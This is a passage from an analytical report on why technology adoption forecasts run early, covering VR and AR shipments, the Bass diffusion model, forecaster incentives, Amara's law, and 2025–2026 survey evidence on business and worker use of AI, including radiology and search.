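For VR, the evidence increasingly suggests that they were wrong. People have been able to buy good headsets for a few hundred dollars since about 2020, so price and quality can't be the whole explanation. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports that shipments in the second quarter of 2026 fell by 37.6 percent for VR devices and by 22.3 percent for mixed-reality headsets, which combine VR with a video view of the room. Higher prices for Meta's headsets probably contributed. Meta now says it will release new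 VR devices only when it has a major breakthrough. VR remains useful for games and some kinds of training, which makes it a niche technology, much as Gartner's analysts described it in 2003.

In Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), the analyst Heather Bellini said the two technologies could transform how people interact with "almost every industry". Ten years later, it is hard to name an industry they have transformed.

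The case that forecasters were merely early is stronger for AR glasses. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of glasses with displays rose by 79.8 percent and made up 46 percent of IDC's headset market, which excludes glasses without displays. Ubrani and Llamas expect display glasses to outsell VR and mixed-reality headsets by 2027. Glasses without displays could also help AR glasses catch on, by getting people used to wearing electronics on their faces and giving manufacturers a reason to improve batteries and chips. It is much easier to sell people who already wear smart glasses every day a pair with a small display than a 600-gram headset.

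If IDC's growth forecasts are right, companies will ship about 50 million devices in 2030. More than half would be glasses without a display, of which IDC (2026) expects 27.3 million. At the same growth rate, shipments would reach Goldman's 125 million in about 2034, nine years late, and only if glasses without a display are counted. People who say that AR is just early should therefore give a new date and say whether the glasses need a display.

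## Why adoption forecasts run early

Most people who made forecasts for 3D printing, the Internet of Things and augmented reality expected too much too soon. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that, for technology forecasts in general, predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so something about hyped technologies must make forecasts run too early. The reasons include how products spread, what else they need before they are useful, who makes the forecasts, and how forecasters reason.

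### The slow start

Marketing researchers often model the spread of a new product with an equation that Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on eleven products. Bass assumed that some people buy a product on their own initiative and that others copy earlier buyers. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in a given year is roughly

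p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures independent buying, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures copying. At launch nobody has the product, so F is zero and only p matters.

The rate of new adoption is this chance multiplied by the share of people still without the product, or (p + qF)(1 − F). The first factor grows as the product spreads and the second shrinks, so adoption speeds up and then slows down. It is fastest at

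t = ln(q / p) / (p + q)

years after launch, when slightly under half of the eventual adopters have joined. The table compares two products with the same q, 0.38. Both eventually win their whole market.

| Years after launch | Adopted, p = 0.03 | Adopted, p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 81% | 26% |
| 15 | 97% | 71% |
| Fastest adoption | Year 6.2 | Year 12.6 |

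The second product takes 10.5 years instead of 4.7 to reach 30 percent adoption, where Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau. The whole delay comes from having fewer people who buy without waiting for others. Forecasters can't easily tell at launch whether those people are 3 percent of the market a year or 0.3 percent, especially when publicity brings in all the enthusiasts at once.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With values in these ranges, the formula puts the fastest adoption anywhere from 5 to 17 years after launch. The notes also give an average of 16 years for sales to peak in developed countries. A new product would therefore have to spread faster than usual to be everywhere in ten years.

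Forecasters can find out before launch how long a product has been in development, which helps predict how quickly people will adopt it. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae found in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (1999) that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch tended to have a lower p and a later sales peak. Accounting for this incubation time significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life. By 2015, engineers had been working on AR displays for decades, which should have made forecasters more cautious about predicting a sudden take-off.

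The model also shows why early growth rates are misleading. In the slower example, the number of adopters grows by 145 percent between the end of the first year and the end of the second. A forecaster who assumed that this rate would continue would expect 13 percent of the market to have adopted by year 5. In the model, only 4.3 percent have adopted by then, and adoption doesn't reach 13 percent until almost year 8. The forecast is too high because percentage growth is highest when there are hardly any adopters, not because the product has disappointed anyone.

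Gartner's forecast for 3D printer shipments ran early because Gartner assumed that shipments would keep doubling. The same explanation fits IDC's forecast that AR and VR revenue would more than double every year. It doesn't fit Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices, because Cisco's starting count was more doubtful than its growth rate.

### Why early sales don't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster needs the ceiling to turn these percentages into numbers of buyers. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students, defines it as the number of customers in the target segment, "all of whom will eventually adopt". Anyone who uses the model therefore assumes from the start that the product will succeed.

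Early sales figures are little help in estimating the ceiling. While few people have the product, the number of new adopters each year is roughly p times the ceiling, plus q times the number of existing adopters. The ceiling affects this number only when multiplied by p, so a market four times as large with a quarter of the p starts almost identically. The table shows two such markets, again with q = 0.38.

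| Years after launch | Adopters, ceiling of 10 million (p = 0.003) | Adopters, ceiling of 40 million (p = 0.00075) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166,000 | 167,000 |
| 5 | 434,000 | 445,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 15 | 7.1 million | 14.9 million |
| 20 | 9.4 million | 32.0 million |

After five years, the totals for the two markets differ by less than 3 percent. Real counts are too imprecise to detect that difference. Research firms' counts of connected devices in 2020, for example, differed by a factor of five. The difference between the two markets becomes clear only when the smaller one starts to run out of new customers, and by then a manufacturer may already have built a factory for the larger one.

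Fitting the model to early data doesn't solve the problem. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted so far. The estimate of q also tends to fall as more years of data come in. A forecaster who trusts an early fit will therefore tend to predict a market that is too small and fills up too quickly.

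This can't explain forecasts that were many times too high. Those are more likely when a forecaster takes the maximum number of buyers from outside the data, for example by assuming that every household might buy a 3D printer. That assumption may be reasonable for refrigerators, but early sales of 3D printers didn't support it.

### Waiting for everything else

Even a product that people want may not spread until other things are in place. The classic example comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened their first central generating stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

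Factory owners often began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. These changes required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and owners were reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked.

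An adoption forecast can be too early even if the forecaster is right about every part. Suppose a technology needs a common standard, a cheap component, trained staff and a redesigned workplace, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Each takes five years on average, but if they arrive independently, the last of the four takes eight years on average. A forecaster who says "five years" because each part should take about five years will be too early 15 times out of 16.

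The benefits of a technology also lag behind its adoption. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes one reason. A company that buys computers also has to train people and work out new procedures. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the result as output. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making goods to redesigning the work, its measured output per worker falls by 5 percent, although it is building something valuable. Later the new procedures raise output, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity because statisticians didn't count the procedures as an investment. The paper estimates that, after adjusting for the uncounted investments that accompany computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

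A company that has gained nothing from a technology can always use the J-curve as an excuse and say that it is still investing. A company that offers this explanation should be able to show what it has spent on training and redesign, and say when it expects the gains.

Much of the delay in the Internet of Things came from missing complements, such as common standards and staff who could interpret the data. Smart electricity meters spread faster, probably because a single utility could choose the standard, train the installers and change its own billing. Missing complements also caused the long wait for printed hearing aids.

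Missing complements are a weaker explanation for the slow adoption of VR. Good headsets have been affordable for years and there are plenty of games for them, so it's hard to name a complement that is still missing. The simpler explanation is that most people don't want to wear a headset very often.

### What forecasters gain from high forecasts

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner over several years. They call firms like it "promissory organisations" because these firms constantly produce claims about the future and judge the claims of others. They cite the innovation researchers Geels and Smit, who argue that people set early promises high to attract money and get a technology onto the agenda, not out of ignorance. An engineer who honestly predicts modest sales in fifteen years may never get the funding to build a prototype.

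A technology's success also leads other vendors to claim they offer it. Fosdick recalls that after Fortune's articles about expert systems in the 1980s, every software advertisement seemed to claim that its product included one.

Forecasters often face little penalty for being wrong. At a conference in about 2006, Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review old predictions in front of more than 200 people. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. The analyst asked who thought this had come true, and very few hands went up. The analyst then asked how many campuses had courses that were partly online, saw a few more hands, and moved on.

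Another prediction was that Western Governors University, an online university founded by a group of American states, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. The audience laughed. The analyst replied that the university had succeeded by making other institutions think about technology, even if it never offered a course. By that standard, the prediction could hardly have failed. Western Governors did later become one of the largest universities in the United States, but nobody who had planned around the prediction in the 1990s could have waited that long.

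Pollock and Williams think that forecasters are more accountable for short-term predictions, which clients may well check, than for long-term ones, which may be so uncertain and far off that nobody can hold the forecaster responsible. This fits Gartner's printer forecasts, which were almost exactly right one year ahead and far too high four years ahead. However, forecasting one year ahead is also much easier.

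Analysts also have reasons to be sceptical. Their clients include buyers, who will stop paying for advice that leads them into bad purchases. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams describe specialists who coach technology companies on presenting themselves to analysts and advise against phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", which experienced analysts distrust. Pollock and Williams argue that such scrutiny has "tamed" part of the hype in the digital economy, but they concede that wilder hype persists.

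Even if every forecaster were honest, the forecasts that become famous would be too high. If ten analysts' forecasts scatter evenly around the right answer, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction, the highest will usually be about three times too high. Vendors put that forecast on their slides, and journalists put it in headlines. People kept citing the 50 billion figure long after most forecasters had moved to lower ones. The same selection affects the record of the three technologies, since forecasts that nobody repeated are harder to find ten years later.

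Incentives explain over-optimistic forecasts best for the Internet of Things, where Ericsson, Cisco and IBM all sold the equipment or services that their forecasts would have required. They are a weaker explanation for 3D printing. Wohlers Associates forecast too low in 2013 and far too high a year later, and its incentives can hardly have changed much in between. Its analysts were more likely caught up in the general excitement of 2014.

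### When high expectations are useful

Sociologists who study expectations object to treating them only as true or false forecasts. *A Sociology of Expectations* describes promises as crucial to the momentum of new ventures, especially before anyone can demonstrate that a product is useful. Someone has to invest in the factory, the standard and the training before that evidence exists. Van Lente, whom Pollock and Williams quote, writes that "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate".

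Moore's law is the best example of a forecast that came true partly because people treated it as a plan. It began as a prediction in the 1960s that microchips would keep getting more complex at a rapid, steady rate. Chip companies believed it and paid for the research needed to keep up.

Pollock and Williams warn against concluding that any prediction will come true if enough people believe it. Whether belief is enough may depend on who has to act. A fairly small number of companies could keep Moore's law going by funding research. But the world could reach 50 billion connected devices only if millions of households and factories that had never heard of the forecast decided the devices were worth buying. Meta's losses on Reality Labs show that a company can invest heavily in an expectation without persuading the public to share it.

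Expectations can also stop a product from succeeding. Pollock and Williams followed an English local council, which they call Melchester, as it chose software to manage its dealings with residents. The council's favourite was a young company that Gartner's analysts had never heard of, and Gartner wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. Another Gartner analyst later met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its being unknown. By then some of the council's staff had turned against the company, and the council soon dropped it. Gartner's initial opinion was one of the reasons, because it gave the doubters an argument against the company.

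The technologies that get the most attention aren't always the most important, either. *After Hype* notes that industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation in the 1980s. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, got far less attention even though they arguably mattered more. Robots look much better in photographs, which may help explain the difference.

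A high forecast can be useful to an industry and still be bad advice for a customer. If a thousand companies invest because of an exaggerated forecast and ten of them build something valuable, society may be better off, even though a hospital that bought from one of the other 990 is not.

### Errors of judgement

People who have nothing to sell also make forecasts that are too early. One common error is to treat early users as typical. Suppose that enthusiasts make up 5 percent of a market and that 60 percent of them still use a new device after a year, while only 5 percent of everyone else would. A trial among enthusiasts suggests that 60 percent of people will keep using it. The true figure for the whole market is less than 8 percent:

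0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.75%

Forecasts for home 3D printing were especially prone to this error. Hobbyists who enjoy adjusting a printer may want one for its own sake, but most households would only want the objects it makes, which they could usually buy more cheaply in a shop.

Adoption forecasts can run early when forecasters confuse what a technology can do with what people want it to do. A 3D printer can make a replacement knob for a cooker, but a family may need only one in ten years. An augmented reality headset can display a meeting in three dimensions, but the participants may be happy with a video call.

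Forecasters also forget that the existing product keeps improving. Suppose a new device is half as good as the one it is meant to replace and improves by 20 percent a year. If the old device doesn't improve, the new one catches up in a little under four years. If the old one improves by 10 percent a year, it takes eight years, and at 15 percent it takes sixteen. AR glasses compete with phones, whose screens, cameras and batteries have all improved since Google Glass came out. Cheaper moulds would likewise lower the production volume at which moulding becomes cheaper than 3D printing.

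The problem that a technology is meant to solve can also change while the technology is being developed, so it may no longer be relevant when it is ready. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, in *Failed technology management*, call the failure to allow for this "future technology myopia". Gartner's metaverse forecast may be an example. It came out in early 2022, when the pandemic had pushed much of people's work and social life online, but many were about to go back to meeting in person.

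These errors explain the AR and VR forecasts better than incentives do. Goldman Sachs did not depend on headset sales, and its analysts published three scenarios, yet even the most pessimistic was probably too high. They had considered slow adoption, but apparently not that most people might see little reason to buy a headset.

### Does Amara's saying hold?

People often respond to a failed forecast by quoting Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. Amara said that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when Amara first said it, and that colleagues remember it from the 1960s or 1970s. The computer scientist J.C.R.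 Licklider quoted a similar maxim in 1965, that we overestimate what people can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

Unlike Licklider's version, Amara's law has no time limit for the short run, so supporters of any technology that is behind schedule can claim that the long run hasn't started yet.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives one reason why people overestimate a technology in the short run and another why they underestimate it in the long run. Excited people lose sight of the mundane obstacles that delay a technology, and they overlook how its consequences compound over long periods. The second reason works if people forecast in straight lines. Suppose someone expects a product to gain 3 percent of its market every year, but it follows the slower Bass curve, with p = 0.003. The forecast is too high in year 5, at 15 percent against an actual figure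 of about 4 percent, and too low in year 15, at 45 percent against 71 percent.

The three records mostly support the first half of the saying but give much less support to the second. Many forecasters in the 2010s assumed rapid compound growth rather than linear growth, and extending it further would have made most of their errors larger. The record contains few forecasts that look more than fifteen years ahead. The clearest one, ING's faster scenario for 3D printing in 2040, counts against Amara's saying because ING later cut its forecast by nine-tenths.

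The second half has better support among people who had already become pessimistic. After MakerBot's decline, few people expected home 3D printers to recover as they have. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams recall bankers in the 1980s who dismissed predictions that cash machines would change their industry and saw the machines only as a more efficient way to do a teller's job. Within a decade, the machines had spread widely and were preparing the way for online banking.

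But these technologies succeeded, and people don't usually quote Amara's law about failures. If The Economist is right that six in ten technologies that enter the trough of disillusionment never get out, pessimists are right about the long run more often than the law implies.

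## Where AI stands on the curve and how widely it is used

According to Gartner, AI has spent all of 2026 in the trough of disillusionment. Over the same months, the share of American businesses that use it rose from 18 to 25 percent. Close to half of American workers now use generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. But they use it for only a small part of their working hours, and most executives say it has not yet affected productivity at their firms.

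### Gartner's placements since 2023

Generative AI first reached the peak on Gartner's 2023 chart of emerging technologies, according to VentureBeat's *Gartner Hype Cycle places generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations*. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) declared it past the peak, because businesses had become less excited about the models and more interested in uses that would pay, though BigDATAwire (2024) describes it as still in the peak region, on the edge of the trough. BigDATAwire (2025) and Security World Market's *The Hype Cycle for AI now goes beyond Gen AI* report that it was in the trough by 2025.

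In 2025, Gartner replaced it at the peak with AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* shows that they were still there a year later.

| Year | Chart | Technology | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Emerging technologies | Generative AI | Peak |
| 2024 | Finance AI | Generative AI in finance | Peak |
| 2024 | Emerging technologies | Generative AI | Past the peak, on the edge of the trough |
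| 2025 | AI | Generative AI | Trough |
| 2025 | AI | AI agents | Peak |
| 2026 | Agentic AI | AI agents | Peak |
| 2026 | Generative AI | 30 separate technologies | None on the plateau |

As with speech recognition, AI's position on the curve depends on the chart. Gartner (2024) placed generative AI in finance at the peak one day before it declared that generative AI in general had passed the peak. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) said that AI as a whole would be in the trough "throughout 2026", but on its other charts that year agents were at the peak and applications such as coding assistants were already on the slope of enlightenment. The statement that "AI is in the trough" may therefore be an accurate quotation of Gartner but wrong about the product a buyer is considering.

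The last row of the table comes from Hwang, a Digital Today reporter summarising an article in The Register. More than half of the target market had already adopted either generative AI applications or the models behind them (the wording could mean either). That is well above Linden and Fenn's 30 percent threshold, so by their rule at least one of these should already have been on the plateau. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) says only that virtual assistants such as ChatGPT will reach the plateau "soon". Gartner now seems to require evidence that a technology pays before placing it there, however many companies have adopted it.

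In Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives, only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, but more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. This was the steepest expected rise of any emerging technology in the survey. Most of the agents in use performed narrow tasks in areas such as software engineering and customer support.

If the executives are right, agents will pass 30 percent within about two years of being at the peak, which leaves very little time for a trough. But the 60 percent reflects what companies intend to do, and a company that deploys a single agent in its help desk would count towards it. Gartner (2026) repeated the result in October and added that companies now worry more about reliability and return on investment than about what the models can do.

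### Does the curve fit?

In November 2023, a few months after Gartner put generative AI at the peak, OpenAI said that 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. By Linden and Fenn's account, hardly anyone should be using a technology when it reaches the peak. Gartner's current description of the peak, as the phase when "product usage increases", fits generative AI better, but it also makes the peak harder to tell apart from ordinary growth.

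The early part of the curve fits businesses quite well. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking companies whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes. Because the question covered every kind of AI, including older machine learning, the share using generative AI cannot have been higher.

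AI fits the curve less well after 2024. By late 2025 the Census figure was about 10 percent. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), Allen calculates that it grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, the year Gartner moved generative AI into the trough. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31 percent in November 2024 to 41 percent a year later, and it grew faster in the last quarter of that period than at any time since the survey began. It had reached 45.2 percent by May 2026, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

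AI use at large US companies seemed to dip for a few weeks in 2025, but it was rising again within months. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed that use at companies with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The Census Bureau had broadened its question in the meantime, so the old and new figures aren't comparable, but under the new wording, use at large companies rose from about 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

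Corporate buyers' confidence did fall. Quagliotto's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, an Economist article from about May 2025, describes a technology boss whose biggest clients kept complaining that they had spent the money and nothing was happening. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their generative AI pilots had risen from 17 to 42 percent in a year. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had cut too many customer service jobs and was rehiring. Security World Market reports that fewer than 30 percent of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the returns. BigDATAwire reports that only 43 percent of organisations thought their data was ready for AI.

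Meanwhile ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, twice as many as in February of that year. A person can start or stop using a chatbot in a minute, but a bank has to connect it to old computer systems, check that it doesn't leak customers' data, and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

Corporate use of AI can also grow while companies are disappointed with it. A company that starts ten pilots and keeps four has abandoned most of them, but it is also a new user of AI. The 42 percent figure is useful to a buyer as evidence that many projects fail, but it doesn't mean that companies are giving up on the technology.

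AI spending also kept rising. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that it would grow by 47 percent worldwide that year, to $2.59 trillion, even though Gartner had said in January that AI was in the trough. The forecast is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because technology vendors are buying the infrastructure, such as chips and servers, that makes up more than 45 percent of the total. Gartner said that ordinary companies had yet to use their spending power.

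So generative AI went through a trough in the mood of the executives Gartner advises, but its use did not fall. A hospital that postponed its plans in 2025 because it expected doctors and nurses to lose interest in chatbots would have misread the curve.

### One economy, many percentages

Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys taken within about a month of each other at the end of 2025. In one, 18 percent of firms used AI. In another, 41 percent of workers used generative AI. In the third, 78 percent of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI, and 54 percent at firms that used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

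Part of the gap exists because most firms are tiny, but most people work for large ones, which use AI more. Willison's chart shows AI use by firm size for the surveys up to early October 2026, and Allen gives the number of firms and workers in each size group.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | About 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
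| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The second column averages about 23 percent when weighted by the number of firms and about 34 percent when weighted by the number of workers. Both are correct, but the second figure means that about 34 percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI somewhere, and many of them may never use it themselves.

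However, weighting can't explain most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the Bureau's own figure for about the same period at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting by employment therefore closes 14 of the 60 points. Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from differences in sampling and in what each survey counts, but the remaining 46 points suggest that the questions and the people answering them matter more.

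Allen offers several such explanations. Companies that answer the Census survey may think it covers only substantial use. About one in ten say they don't know. The survey that produced 78 percent goes to senior executives, who may know more about their firms but may also feel pressure to say they are using AI.

The wording of a survey question alone can change the result. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about using AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", the national figure jumped from about 10 percent to more than 17 percent. The figure for manufacturers rose by 159 percent, from roughly 5 to 12 percent. A factory might use AI to write advertisements or answer emails but not on the production line, so the old question was a better measure of AI use in production.

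An executive order led the Bureau to change the question again in October 2026, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name doesn't seem to have affected the national figure much. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives it as 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

A more misleading number comes from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but the data covers only businesses that use Ramp. The figure is about twice the Census figure, even though it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, most likely because Ramp's customers are much keener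 on AI than the average business. The data is still good for following the same customers' spending over time or comparing industries. Information companies pay for AI most often, and hotels and restaurants least often.

Surveys of the public need the same careful reading. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools. The underlying Census Bureau survey, from June 2025, asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so a parent who has never used a chatbot counts if their child used one for homework.

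Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The American figure for the end of 2025 was slightly lower, but the two figures can't show which side is ahead, because the American survey includes the smallest firms, and 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees.

Companies report even larger user counts, but these give less information about how people use the product. The Economist article reports that more than 1.5 billion people a month were using the AI summaries in Google's search results by 2025. Many of them had just searched for something and found an AI answer at the top of the page. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are better evidence of demand because they had to open the product themselves, though asking one question a week was enough to be counted.

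Revenue seems like a harder test, since a customer has decided that the product is worth the money, but it matters who the customer is. According to the same article, most of the AI revenue of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses in 2025 came from AI labs and start-ups, some of which the three companies had helped to finance. A lab that rents chips to train a model is a real customer, but its spending doesn't show that a hospital or an insurer has found a use for the model.

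### How much people use it

Many people who use AI use it only a little. Allen reports that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study by Gallup and two non-profit groups in which 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly. Allen's figure for weekly use of generative AI alone is higher, at 35 percent, so surveys that ask workers nearly the same thing can differ by seven points.

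Hours of use are more informative than the share of workers who use AI. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all American working hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of them. If the 45.2 percent of workers who use it work average hours, the average user spends about 14 percent of the working week with it (6.3 / 0.452), or five and a half hours out of 40, and saves a little under two hours.

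The saving averages about 53 minutes a week across all workers. If they turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would be a little over 2 percent higher than without the technology, or about 0.6 percent a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. That is a noticeable gain for an economy, but the figure relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, and some of them probably used it to finish early. The figure may also miss work that agents do unsupervised, which was a small part of the total in May but could grow.

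Executives report much lighter use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69 percent of firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The share of firms is also lower when adoption is defined more strictly. In a Gartner survey, 22 percent of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach.

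Someone who hears a percentage should therefore ask what claim it is meant to support. The table matches some common claims with the American figure that best tests each.

| Claim | Best measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most businesses use AI | Census Bureau survey, counting each firm once | 25% (October 2026) |
| Most people work for a business that uses AI | Census Bureau survey, weighted by employment | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
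| Most workers use generative AI | Survey of workers | 45% (May 2026) |
| AI is part of most people's daily work | Workers who used it every day last week | 12% (November 2025) |
| People do much of their work with AI | Share of working hours | 6.3% (May 2026) |

None of the five claims is true yet on these figures. The second is the most uncertain, because it would be true by a wide margin if judged by the executives' answers. The third could become true within about a year, since the share rose 4.5 points in the six months to May.

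### What AI has changed so far

All of these figures measure use. To show transformation, a researcher needs to find a change in what an industry produces, what it costs, or how many people and steps it takes, as happened with hearing aids. Workers' opinions provide some evidence. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. AI seems to be helping them do the same job better.

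Jones (2026) also uses Gallup data in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* and finds that workers who use AI report gains in speed and creativity. But AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so a simple comparison with other workers would wrongly attribute those existing advantages to AI.

Few firms report that AI has affected jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 percent of the answers were "no change", while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The answers had been nearly the same two years earlier, when only about 5 percent of firms used AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms in the past three years. They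 expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

Workers can become much faster at a task while their firm gains little, because the task is only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 percent of the time a team needs to release a new version of its software, and that AI makes the coding three times as fast. (The figures are invented.) The release then takes

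0.60 + 0.40 / 3 = 0.73

of the original time, so the team can produce about 1.4 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time at all, this team would manage only 1.67 times as many releases until it also sped up design, testing and review.

A researcher who timed only the coding would conclude that the team had become three times as productive. The number of finished releases is a better measure, and the number of people who use them is better still, because extra releases that nobody wants are worth little.

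The executives' reports about their own firms are roughly consistent with the time savings, since a gain of 0.6 percent a year is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in a firm's productivity. The productivity J-curve offers a more hopeful explanation, that the larger benefits are still to come. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out, but it would be premature to count those gains as a transformation.

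## How forecasts of AI adoption have turned out so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they have overestimated how quickly it would displace a profession or an established product. Forecasts of how many companies would use AI, or give up on it, often can't be scored because the forecasters didn't say exactly what they were counting.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. His reason, quoted in Inside Story, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Deep learning is the method behind most modern AI. He then added, "It might be ten years", which moves the deadline from 2021 to 2026.

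Radiologists are in short supply in the United States a decade after Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete. The country has about 10 percent more radiologists than it did ten years ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary rose 9 percent to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a figure cited by the economist Joshua Gans.

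The forecast was wrong as career advice. Hinton said in 2025 that it had been purely about image analysis. On that reading it was a claim about what AI would be able to do, and no single measure compares AI with radiologists across all the kinds of scan they read. Gans argues that AI has done well where the data is clean and the task is to detect something specific, but that such cases are a minority. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, a ten-year forecast made in 2016 would still count as a success if it came true as late as 2029.

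Even a program that reads scans very well doesn't replace a radiologist, who also consults other doctors, monitors patients and sometimes performs procedures. The law also allows the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid to pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiology case loads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster, although an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations.

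### Search engines

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" as people took their questions to chatbots. It gave no figure for search volume at the time. A month later, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told the analyst responsible, Alan Antin, that the number had seemed "crazy". Antin explained that chatbots were becoming more reliable, but also said, "We don't do the calculations of how many searches there are".

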